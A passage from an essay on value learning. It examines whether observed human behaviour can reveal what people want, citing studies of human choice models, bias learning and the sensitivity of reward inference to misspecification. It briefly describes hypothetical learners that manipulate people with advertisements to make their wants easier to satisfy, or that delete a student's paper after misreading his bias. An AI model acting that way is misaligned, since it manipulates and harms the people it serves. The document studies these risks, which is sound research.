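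But the reader assumes that variable names such as "card estimate" mean what they appear to mean. Neurons have no labels, so a scientist would have to work out which activity represents a belief and which represents a want. Scientists usually do this by comparing the activity with what people do and say, which brings back the same assumptions. Brain data could still narrow the possibilities a good deal. If the part of Ann's brain that tracked the quality of her coffee also drove her choice of the cafe, Carol's explanation could only be right if Ann's brain worked in a far stranger way.

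### When the ambiguity is harmless

For narrow tasks, much of this may not matter. Christiano accepts that IRL works where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Driving is such a task, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't, because the consequences spread far beyond what a simple model covers. The Google Maps study fits his account, since drivers rarely take the route they like least.

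A machine can also safely copy the person, since Ann, Beth and Carol all behave the same way. The danger grows when it tries to do better than the person, or acts in a world where the same actions have different results.

A narrow task can also become harmful if the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Their formalism also allows the reading that the advertisements pushed people into behaviour that serves their wants badly, and both readings fit the sales figures. A system that gives even a small probability to the first reading may have an incentive to change people's behaviour, if the new apparent wants are much easier to satisfy.

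### What would settle the point

A one-line proof shows that, without any assumptions, behaviour does not determine what people want. The open question is whether a short list of assumptions that nearly everybody accepts would be enough.

Researchers could test the proposed assumptions on artificial agents. They would give each agent a known reward function and a set of realistic biases, then give its complete policy to a learner that had those assumptions but no description of the biases. If the learner recovered the wrong rewards, the assumptions would be inadequate however much human data was available. Success would be encouraging, but people may not be built from a planner and a reward function as these agents are.

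Another test would be to give separate panels of human judges in several countries the same detailed records of people's lives, including their beliefs, reasons and later regrets, and ask which actions were mistakes. If the panels agreed on nearly all of them, a learner could start from the assumptions they share, and collecting more records would make sense. If they still disagreed about the smoker after reading everything he had said about himself, the dispute would be about what counts as a mistake. *Normative assumptions* treats assumptions about this as part of the definition of what a person wants. On that view, somebody would have to choose a definition, and more observations of the smoker would not settle which one.

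## How much more data does a realistic model of the human require?

Even if the panels of judges agreed about which of the smoker's actions were mistakes, a learner would still need a model of the human that could find such mistakes in people the judges had never read about. A noisy-rationality model takes little data to fit, but it is crude. A more realistic model needs more data, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could collect enough.

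### Rigid and flexible models

A rigid model has few parameters and needs little data to set them, but no amount of data will correct a mistake in the model's form. A flexible model has enough parameters to fit almost any pattern, but with little data it also fits noise.

Suppose the woman at lunch goes to the cafe on 80% of wet days and 60% of dry ones, and half of all days are wet. A rigid model with a single rate for every day settles on 70% and is always 10 percentage points out. A flexible model estimates a separate rate for each of k kinds of day. After N lunches, spread evenly over the kinds of day, the expected squared errors are about

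rigid: 0.01 + 0.2/N  flexible: 0.2k/N.

The 0.01 is the square of the permanent 10-point error, and the 0.2 reflects the randomness of a single choice. With two kinds of day, the flexible model is more accurate after 20 lunches. If ten yes-or-no circumstances matter, such as rain, a deadline or a friend's visit, there are 1,024 kinds of day. If the rigid model's permanent error stays the same, the flexible model then needs about 20,000 lunches to match the rigid one.

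A designer can assume a model of the human, take one from psychology, or have the learner fit a flexible one to people's choices. Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into their systems, and that they have to reply that none exists. The assumption that people are rational can be applied to any situation but is often false. Psychologists' long list of biases is more accurate in particular situations, but it is hard to predict which bias will dominate in a new one.

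Rohin Shah defended noisy rationality as a default model of human behaviour in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. He thinks a model mainly needs to give every action some probability and better actions more. He still expects noisy rationality to need more data than a model that correctly describes people's biases, and to treat a mistake people always make as something they want.

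### Choices between gambles

The best measurements of this trade-off come from choices between gambles. Most people would turn down a bet with equal chances of winning and losing $100, even though they would break even on average. Gambles are useful here because the researcher knows how much money is at stake, and so roughly what people want, and only has to learn how they choose.

The best-known psychological model is prospect theory, which values a gamble at

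V = π(p₁)v(x₁) + π(p₂)v(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible payoffs and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. The function π distorts the probabilities, and v treats gains and losses differently. A more recent model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), predicts that a person picks gamble A over gamble B when

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0.

BEV is her best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and e is random noise. She gets ST by imagining a few possible outcomes, with biases such as expecting the worst or treating all outcomes as equally likely. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes how BEAST simulates 4,000 people who differ in six properties. BEAST's designers fitted only the upper limit of each property's range, so the model is very rigid.

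Entrants in a 2015 competition received 90 pairs of gambles, with the share of people who had chosen each gamble, and had to predict the shares for other pairs. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compares results from this competition, a larger one in 2018 and the paper's own much larger dataset, choices13k. It measures error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares.

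| Pairs of gambles for training | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Four standard learning algorithms | 0.055 to 0.074 |
| 90 | BEAST | 0.0099 |
| 90 | Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 |
| 90 | Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0053 |
| 210 | Revised BEAST | 0.0070 |
| 210 | Competition winner, machine learning with BEAST's help | 0.0057 |
| 210 | Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0048 |
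| about 10,400 | Random forest, a standard learning algorithm | 0.0141 |
| about 10,400 | Network without pretraining | 0.0095 |
| about 10,400 | Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0095 |

Errors can be compared fairly when the number of pairs is the same. With 90 pairs, the standard algorithms typically missed by 23 to 27 percentage points and BEAST by about 10. Errors for different numbers of pairs are not directly comparable, because the test problems differ and each share in choices13k comes from only about 16 people, which adds noise.

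The winning algorithm in the 2018 competition, which provided 210 pairs for training, relied on the behavioural theory BEAST. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the algorithm received BEAST's prediction as an input, along with 13 features built from BEAST's assumptions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. An entry with no machine learning came second, and was not significantly worse than the winner. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. These results count against Ho and Griffiths's claim that "relatively generic machine learning models" beat the psychological theories with this amount of training data.

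Plonsky and colleagues also express accuracy as a number of people. A researcher could predict the next person's choice from the average choice of people who have already faced the same problem. She would have to observe about 24 people for that average to beat the winning entry's prediction, 23 to beat the purely psychological entry, and 15 to beat the entry without theory. So a good theory saved a substantial amount of data on every new problem.

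The theory has to be good, however. On choices where people received no feedback about earlier results, BEAST's error was 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for the best version of prospect theory. BEAST had the advantage of being fitted to additional kinds of problem, but prospect theory was designed to explain choices of this kind.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

For choices13k, Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles from online workers, and used 80% of the pairs for training. With this much data, networks given only the gambles' payoffs and probabilities did well.

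Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used data on this scale to search for theories as well as predictions. They expressed theories of choice as restrictions on a network. Expected utility theory, for example, says that the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

exp(p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …).

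This is noisy rationality with an unknown function u for the value of money. The researchers let a network learn the shape of u instead of choosing a formula for it. They could do the same for prospect theory's π, or remove all restrictions on the network. Ho and Griffiths report that the unrestricted network beat every existing theory when trained on all the data, but a mixture of classic theories did equally well and reached high accuracy with far less data.

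Bourgin and colleagues found another way to combine theory with flexibility. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles, used BEAST to predict the choices, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained it further on real choices in very small steps, so it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST while correcting its errors. They call the result a *cognitive model prior*.

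With about 100 pairs from choices13k, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for the same network without pretraining. With about 400 pairs, its error was 0.0138, slightly lower than that of a random forest trained on all 10,400. By that comparison, the theory replaced about 96% of the human data. The advantage of pretraining shrank with more data, to 0.0009 with a quarter of the training set and almost nothing with all of it.

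This is the best evidence that a realistic model can be learned from a practical amount of data, but the reduction depends on already having a model like BEAST. Psychologists had studied choices between gambles for decades before anyone built it. Nobody has a comparable model of how people choose a career, so a learner modeling that choice would start out much more like the network without pretraining.

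### One model for many experiments

Marcel Binz and colleagues point out in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) that prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn, plan or explore. They tried to cover all of these with one model, Centaur, by further training a 70-billion-parameter language model on Psych-101, a written record of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models, and also made predictions about some new tasks.

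Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller language models on the same data to find out which part of this scale mattered. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in the same experiments, as long as training could adjust enough of the model. Adding participants helped less and less. For their largest model, successive doublings of the data lowered the error by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats per choice.

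New experiments were much harder to predict. On 18 experiments the models had not seen, the eight models compared most closely had errors ranging from 0.79 to 1.03 nats per choice, while their errors on familiar experiments were within 0.03 nats of one another. Only three of the 14 models did better on the new experiments than a 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on human choices. Ten million choices were therefore enough for familiar tasks but prepared the models poorly for unfamiliar ones.

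Adding more kinds of experiment might help where adding participants does not. Oh and Gobet could not test this, because they kept all 160 experiments in every version of their data. Psych-101 also never follows one person across several experiments, so a learner cannot use it to infer whether someone who is impatient with money is also impatient in a game. The panel data that Steinhardt and Evans call for is needed to model the human as well as to learn what people want.

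Researchers disagree about what such models have learned. Some critics found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions, or removed everything except the person's earlier choices. That would suggest that Centaur continues patterns without using the problem the person faced. But these tests covered only four experiments each. Oh and Gobet ran similar tests on 27 experiments and found that, without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback people received with vague words such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing.

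Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The models' predictions hardly changed when the trials were independent, but did change when each offer depended on the person's previous answer. Together with the other tests, this is good evidence that the models use the content of a task. It doesn't show that the models explain anyone's choices, since they don't specify how a person gets from a problem to a choice, and Oh and Gobet don't claim otherwise.

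For learning values, this difference matters more than the last few points of accuracy. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, even perfect predictions of Ann's behaviour would not show which parts reflect what she wants and which are errors, while a psychological theory at least proposes a way to separate them.

Predictive models can still help improve such theories. Where the network predicts people's choices and the theory does not, the theory has a pattern left to explain. Ho and Griffiths describe a study that applied this method to more than 10 million human judgements about whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The network helped the researchers identify features that their simpler, readable model lacked. Oh and Gobet also cite GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes psychological theories as short computer programs. These programs matched or beat both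 Centaur and the best handmade theories.

### Learning biases and wants together

Researchers knew the payoffs in the gamble experiments, but an IRL learner has to infer the rewards and the biases at the same time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that wrongly attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards may conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete the paper so that he can enjoy writing it again.

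To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah and colleagues trained a network to act as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, with a map of the world as an additional input. To fit the observed behaviour, the learner can adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

Both of their algorithms assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah told Filan that he could not define "the same way" formally. In practice it meant using one network for all the tasks and relying on the tendency of networks to find simple solutions. Each algorithm also needs a further assumption:

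- **Algorithm 1** assumes that the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It learns her planner from those, then holds the planner fixed and infers her rewards in the rest.
- **Algorithm 2** assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the planner on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit hers.

They tested both on simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people gave too much weight to nearby rewards, planned only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version. The scores below are the share of the greatest possible reward that a machine would earn by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred.

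| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Noisy, tempted by nearby rewards | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

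On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either of the standard models, but the extra assumptions were essential. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, Algorithm 2 scored 3%, about what a machine would score using a random reward function.

The last column shows the scores when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation of near-optimal planning. The score for an optimal person rose to 98%, and they concluded that the inaccuracy of the network planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. That is true for the people without noise, but their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact planner did so badly with some of the noisy people that its average score was well below those of both algorithms.

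Either way, the learner received 8,000 complete policies, each giving the person's choice in every open square of a grid. At least half of each grid's 196 squares were open, so the policies contained at least 784,000 decisions. A real person taking five seconds per decision would need about 1,100 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 policies throughout, so fewer might have been enough. The scores also overstate how well the learner inferred the rewards, since a machine can do nearly as well as possible in these grids by finding the best square and staying there.

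Algorithm 1's assumption may be easier to meet with real people than it sounds. Filan suggested paying them in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win, then under standard decision theory two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one, so the experimenter knows her rewards up to scale. But people often depart from that theory in how they treat probabilities, as prospect theory describes. The experimenter has to count this as a bias rather than as part of what they want, which is a normative assumption.

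### People who are still learning

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person's way of planning stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An ordinary IRL method would treat her early experiments as evidence of her tastes.

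They first assume only that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average reward she loses by not making the best choice shrinks towards zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a machine that copies her previous choice then loses at most one unit more in total than she does. But it cannot always recover her full reward function, even with unlimited data. For example, if she watches a thriller every night from the start, the assumption fits both a love of thrillers and dislike of everything else, and an equal liking for all films.

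They get further by assuming that she follows noisy rationality with her current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The machine counts how often she has chosen each option and converts the shares into rewards:

R_t(a) = (1/β) × (ln p_t(a) − average of ln p_t over all options).

Here p_t(a) is the share of her past choices that went to option a. The formula fixes the average reward at zero, because choices reveal only differences. With high probability, the largest error in any option's reward after t choices is at most about

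(2/βκ) × √(2L/t) + f(t)/(κt).

L is a logarithmic term, and κ is the probability of the least likely option, either in her record so far or once she has finished learning, whichever is smaller. The first part of the bound comes from the randomness of her choices. The second comes from the time she takes to learn, and f(t) is an upper limit on the total error in her own estimates up to time t.

If f(t) grows as √t, both parts of the bound shrink at about the same rate, and halving it takes roughly four times as many choices, about the same as for someone who already knew her own tastes. If she learns more slowly and f(t) grows as t^0.75, halving the second part takes 16 times as many choices. The bound is also loose when she rarely picks some option, because κ is then small.

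These results include no human data, and the machine has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the model requires people to eventually estimate their own rewards perfectly, which real people may never do. The results still show that learning from a changing demonstrator need not take a prohibitive amount of data, provided that she learns fairly quickly and keeps trying the alternatives.

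### From gambles to plans

Choosing a gamble takes a few seconds, and its description contains everything relevant to the choice. Planning can go wrong in many more ways. Someone who chooses between five actions at each of ten steps has nearly 10 million possible sequences to consider. They may also misjudge the odds, forget an option or give up halfway.

A small change to a gamble can alter how people choose. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 people which of two customers a supplier should target with a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise the first customer's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or the second's from 5% to 10%. Half the participants saw only these figures. The others also saw the resulting chances of zero, one and two sales, which turned the problem into a choice between ordinary gambles.

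The first group relied mainly on the most visible numbers, such as the size of the increase and the customer's final chance of buying. A version of prospect theory that used the hidden chances of each result still predicted choices well, but Hong and colleagues consider it implausible that people worked those chances out. The second group seemed to use the same simple method but also to consider how much the displayed gamble was worth. In ordinary life people aren't shown the chances, so a model fitted to choices13k may describe a way of choosing that they seldom use.

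Oh and Gobet cite a large study of planning that used 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the game 4-in-a-row. A network trained on these moves revealed failures in an existing psychological model of how players look ahead. The researchers used the moves they had, so this doesn't show that planning requires tens of millions of observations. The goal of the game was also known.

Ho and Griffiths think the theory of *resource rationality* may transfer better to new situations than networks trained on one kind of task. It assumes that people pursue their goals as well as they can, given the time and effort that thinking takes and the limits of memory and attention. If that is roughly right, a learner could estimate a person's limits from short tasks and use them to predict her mistakes in longer ones.

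An experiment could test this directly by having the same people do tasks of one, two, four and eight steps, with payment in lottery tickets so that the rewards were known. At each length, researchers would measure how many tasks each model needed to reach the same accuracy, comparing a noisy-rationality model, a psychological theory, and a network with and without pretraining. They would then give the models new eight-step tasks with the rewards hidden and measure how well each inferred them.

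The most informative test would compare a model fitted to tasks of up to four steps with one fitted to tasks of eight. If both did equally well on the new tasks, people's biases would carry over from short plans to longer ones, and easily collected data on short tasks could replace much of the data that is harder to collect. If every doubling in length needed a large new dataset, flexible models would soon require impractical amounts of data, and a learner would have to rely on theory for anything as long as a career. Eight steps in a laboratory take only minutes, so researchers would also need some tasks that lasted for weeks, such as saving towards a prize while being offered smaller ones every day.

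## Does a small error in the model of the human ruin the result?

Even a model fitted to weeks of people's saving and spending would be slightly wrong, because nobody has a full theory of how people choose. The benefit of more data depends on how such an error affects the inferred reward, and researchers disagree about that.

### Random error and model error

In the lunch example, the woman values the cafe one unit above the park and β is 1. Suppose the cafe closes on one day in three, and the learner, which sees only where she eats, assumes it is always open. She picks the cafe on 73% of the days when it is open, which is 49% of all days. Under noisy rationality, choosing the cafe on a share p of days implies a preference for it of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the learner infers that she prefers the park by 0.05 units.

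More lunches make this worse. After 100 lunches, the estimate has a random error of about 0.2 units, which is too large to show which place she prefers. After 10,000, the random error is down to 0.02, and the learner assigns a probability of about 99% to her preferring the park. The error from the wrong model stays at 1.05 units however many lunches are added. With unlimited data, a learner settles on the reward function that best predicts her behaviour under its model, and if the model is wrong, that function may not be hers.

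In 2020, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this kind of mistake, in which the learner is wrong about which options a person had. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes some of these mistakes as catastrophic. Mistakes about what a person knows have similar effects. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed has to explain the trip some other way, perhaps by inferring that she likes walks. If she keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner that assumes she remembers them may infer that she wants to keep resetting them.

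Mistaking a beginner for an expert can do less lasting harm. Suppose the woman is new to the office, chooses at random for her first 20 lunches, and then goes to the cafe 73% of the time. A learner that treats her habits as settled from the start infers a preference of about 0.47 units after 40 lunches and 0.94 after 400. The error fades because she stops learning. If she changed offices every month, she would always be a beginner and the error would remain.

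### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which the learner misunderstands how a person plans. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which is tedious and subtracts one from her total reward, or waits, which subtracts nothing. Some time after doing the work, she receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never.

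People who put things off often behave as if they discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward R that is t days away at

R/(1 + kt),

where k measures impatience. The constant discounting in most IRL methods values the same reward at γᵗR, so every extra day of delay takes off the same percentage. Under the hyperbolic formula, the first day takes off the most. If k is 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, while delaying it from ten days away to eleven takes off only 8%.

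Suppose the paper is worth 4 units to Alice, she receives them two days after finishing, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.50, because tomorrow's tedium counts for only half, so she waits. The next morning she gets the same answer and waits again. On day nine she can no longer put it off, so she works, because 0.33 is more than the 0 she would get from not writing the paper. A week before the nine days began, though, she would have preferred working on the first day (0.28) to the second (0.25).

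A learner watching her might consider three explanations. The figures here assume that β is 5 and ignore the small penalty for delay.

- **She doesn't care.** The paper is worth only 0.8 units, less than the tedium, so she waits with a probability of 73% each day.
- **She cares and is patient.** The paper is worth 4 units and she doesn't discount. Waiting a day costs her nothing, so she is equally likely to work or wait until day nine, when she almost certainly works.
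- **She cares and discounts hyperbolically.** She waits with a probability of 70% on each of the first eight days, and works on day nine with a probability of 84%.

The first learner assumes noisy rationality without discounting, so it considers only the first two explanations and starts by giving each 50%. The second learner also starts by giving 50% to "she doesn't care", but gives 25% to each of the other two.

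| Alice's latest choice | First learner: chance she doesn't care | Second learner: chance she doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Day 1, waits | 59% | 55% |
| Day 2, waits | 68% | 59% |
| Day 3, waits | 76% | 63% |
| Day 4, waits | 82% | 66% |
| Day 5, waits | 87% | 68% |
| Day 6, waits | 91% | 70% |
| Day 7, waits | 93% | 72% |
| Day 8, waits | 95% | 73% |
| Day 9, works | 85% | 46% |

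Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version, in which the learners also had to infer how noisy Alice was and how steeply she discounted. After six days, the learner that didn't model discounting was very confident that she didn't care about the paper, while the other never became confident of this. When Alice finally did the work, the first learner returned to roughly its starting estimate, because it could now explain all her behavior as noise. They add that a longer deadline would widen the gap.

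If Alice treats five papers this way, the first learner in the table reaches odds of more than 5,000 to 1 that she doesn't care. The second reaches odds of about 22 to 1 that she cares and procrastinates. Both learners have the same 45 days of data, but the data help only the one that had the right explanation on its list.

### Right 99% of the time

A model that is wrong about a person's goals can predict her behavior better than one that is right about them. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her actual goal could be right every day, but a few small mistakes about how she pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%.

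The same thing happens with the usual measure of fit, the total of −ln P over everything she did. If the wrong theory gives the boring task a 99% chance every day, its total is 5.6. To match that, the right theory must give her actual choices an average probability of about 94.6%. If it gives them 94%, because it allows for some uncertainty about how she plans, the wrong theory fits better. If the goal is a thousand days away, and the wrong theory gives the boring task a 99.9% chance every day and is right on 999 of them, the required average rises to 99.2%. A learner needs long records of life to detect the goal at all, but longer records also require a more accurate model.

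Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. A student who reads only the chapters on the syllabus behaves differently from one who reads for pleasure, so the right theory should predict such details better. They find the objection reasonable but give a precedent against relying on it. Linguists thought sentences had a tree-like structure, yet language models that ignored this structure and predicted each word from the preceding words did better than models that used it.

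The wrong theory does fail when circumstances change. If someone offers the woman a short cut to her goal, the theory predicts that she will carry on with the boring task. Seeing her take the short cut once could be more informative than observing another 99 ordinary days. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that learners should concentrate on accuracy in the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as this one.

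### A tiny error and a bound

These examples show that a wrong model can mislead a learner, but their errors are fairly large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error could do the same. They measured the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is the natural log of an action's true probability minus the natural log of the probability the model gives it, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

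Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, some possible person stays within that limit in every situation, and each observed action is the one she was most likely to take. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for her is more than half the largest possible.

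To construct this person, the proof starts with someone who fits the model and makes her more likely to choose actions in a very narrow band around each observed action. In the paper's illustration, actions run from 0 to 1, and a reward parameter θ sets which end is better. When θ is near 0, the person greatly overvalues actions in a narrow band around 1. The learner sees one action at 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is near 0. The band can be arbitrarily narrow, so her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's.

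But such a person would rarely act within the sliver, so a learner would rarely see the misleading observation. Hong and colleagues make the same point and think the case is unlikely in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person and dataset, but it leaves open what happens with ordinary people and typical data.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

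average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where θ* is the true reward parameters, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. The theorem assumes that the correct model would recover θ* from the same data, so it covers the error from a wrong model and leaves out random error.

Suppose a learner assumes that β is 1 for the woman at lunch, when it is 0.8, and knows that her preference lies between −2 and 2 units. She goes to the cafe 69% of the time instead of the 73% the model predicts for her true preference of 1 unit. The divergence is about 0.004 nats and c is about 0.09, so the formula allows an error of up to 0.3 units. With unlimited data, the learner would infer a preference of 0.8 units, so the actual error is 0.2. Because the formula limits the squared error, cutting the divergence to a hundredth reduces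 the limit on the error itself only to a tenth.

The condition roughly means that as an outcome becomes more valuable, an action that has lost appeal can't regain it. For instance, raising the reward for chocolate shouldn't make anyone switch to vanilla. But the condition can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give a grid of nine squares in which moving up is best when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Plans can easily follow this pattern. A student might take the bus if she has very little money or a lot of work to do on the way, and drive otherwise.

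They then tested the relationship in simulations. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3, and 30% of her moves went astray. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal. When the person underestimated the chance of going astray, or gave too little weight to the future, the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, for simulated players who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play. There the learner inferred the pad's position from 10,000 observations at a time.

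Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players' pooled games and treated it as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this network with near-perfect play. The error in the inferred position fell as the network's share of the mix rose, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inference.

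This is encouraging, but these improved models were easier to obtain than real improvements would be. The researchers made each model more accurate by mixing in more of the truth. A psychologist who improves a theory may correct one bias but not another, or fit common situations better and important ones worse. The learner also had only one number to infer, and was given the players' goal of landing on the pad.

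### Which errors each model tolerates

In 2022, Skalse and Abate asked exactly which errors in each standard model of the human are tolerable when the learner has unlimited data. They used two standards of success. The weaker one requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger one also requires it to rank all other policies correctly, which matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

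| Model of the human | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Noisy rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

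The first entry for noisy rationality allows the woman to make almost any kind of mistake, provided that in every situation she does the best thing more often than anything else. Alice doesn't meet this condition, since she usually waits on days when working would be slightly better. Neither does anyone who gives in to a bad habit more often than not, and it is most important for a machine to tell wants from errors in people like these.

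None of the three models is robust, under either standard, to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2022 they had expected that it would give one. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies the same way. If γ or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach 0.5, which they describe as very large.

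Potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing behaviour, helps to explain the result. Suppose a woman prefers the park to the cafe by one unit, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives her 1,000 units for being in the cafe and subtracts 900 for the walk there. The two cancel out, as in Dora's case, because discounting reduces the 1,000 units to 900. If her discount factor is really 0.91, and a machine uses the correct figure to plan with this reward function, the 1,000 units are reduced only to 910, so going to the cafe gains her 10 units. That outweighs her preference for the park, so the machine takes her to the cafe every day.

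A learner that favours small rewards would never choose such numbers, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of these results. But whoever sets the restriction must be sure that it doesn't exclude the true reward function. The discount factor is also hard to guess, since Skalse and Abate cite a wide range of estimates for how steeply people discount the future.

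They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, arbitrarily small differences in behaviour can correspond to reward functions that are nearly the maximum distance apart. A person who prefers the cafe by a thousandth of a unit behaves almost exactly like one who prefers the park by the same amount, although they rank the two places in opposite orders. But the distance measure does not account for how much is at stake. Either person would lose only a thousandth of a unit by being taken to the wrong place, so a distance near 1 does not always mean serious harm.

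Skalse and Abate object, for the opposite reason, to how Hong and colleagues measured error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the cafe are numerically close but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same choice. They also point out that the bound requires the data to single out one reward function, which rarely happens, and that Hong and colleagues didn't establish whether strong log-concavity should hold under typical conditions. I think these objections are right about the theorem, but they don't explain away the experiments, in which ordinary biases produced moderate errors. The two groups are mostly answering different questions, since Skalse and Abate ask what could happen in the worst case and Hong and colleagues ask what happened in a few typical cases.

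### Irrationality that helps the learner

Mistakes can reveal how strongly a person prefers something. A perfectly rational woman always goes to the cafe, whether she prefers it by a tenth of a unit or by ten, but a woman who sometimes makes mistakes goes there a little over half the time in the first case and nearly always in the second.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this holds for several biases. In one of their simulations, a driver merging into traffic has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed. Identifying the right one would take ln 4, or 1.39, nats of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function she had, so her driving revealed only 0.004 nats. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed,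 so her driving revealed 0.70 nats.

They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random worlds. With the longest records, seven of the eight were more informative than perfect rationality at the best setting for each. Choosing the best setting afterwards somewhat exaggerates how informative irrationality is. The learner also knew the kind of bias and its exact strength, which nobody would know about a real person.

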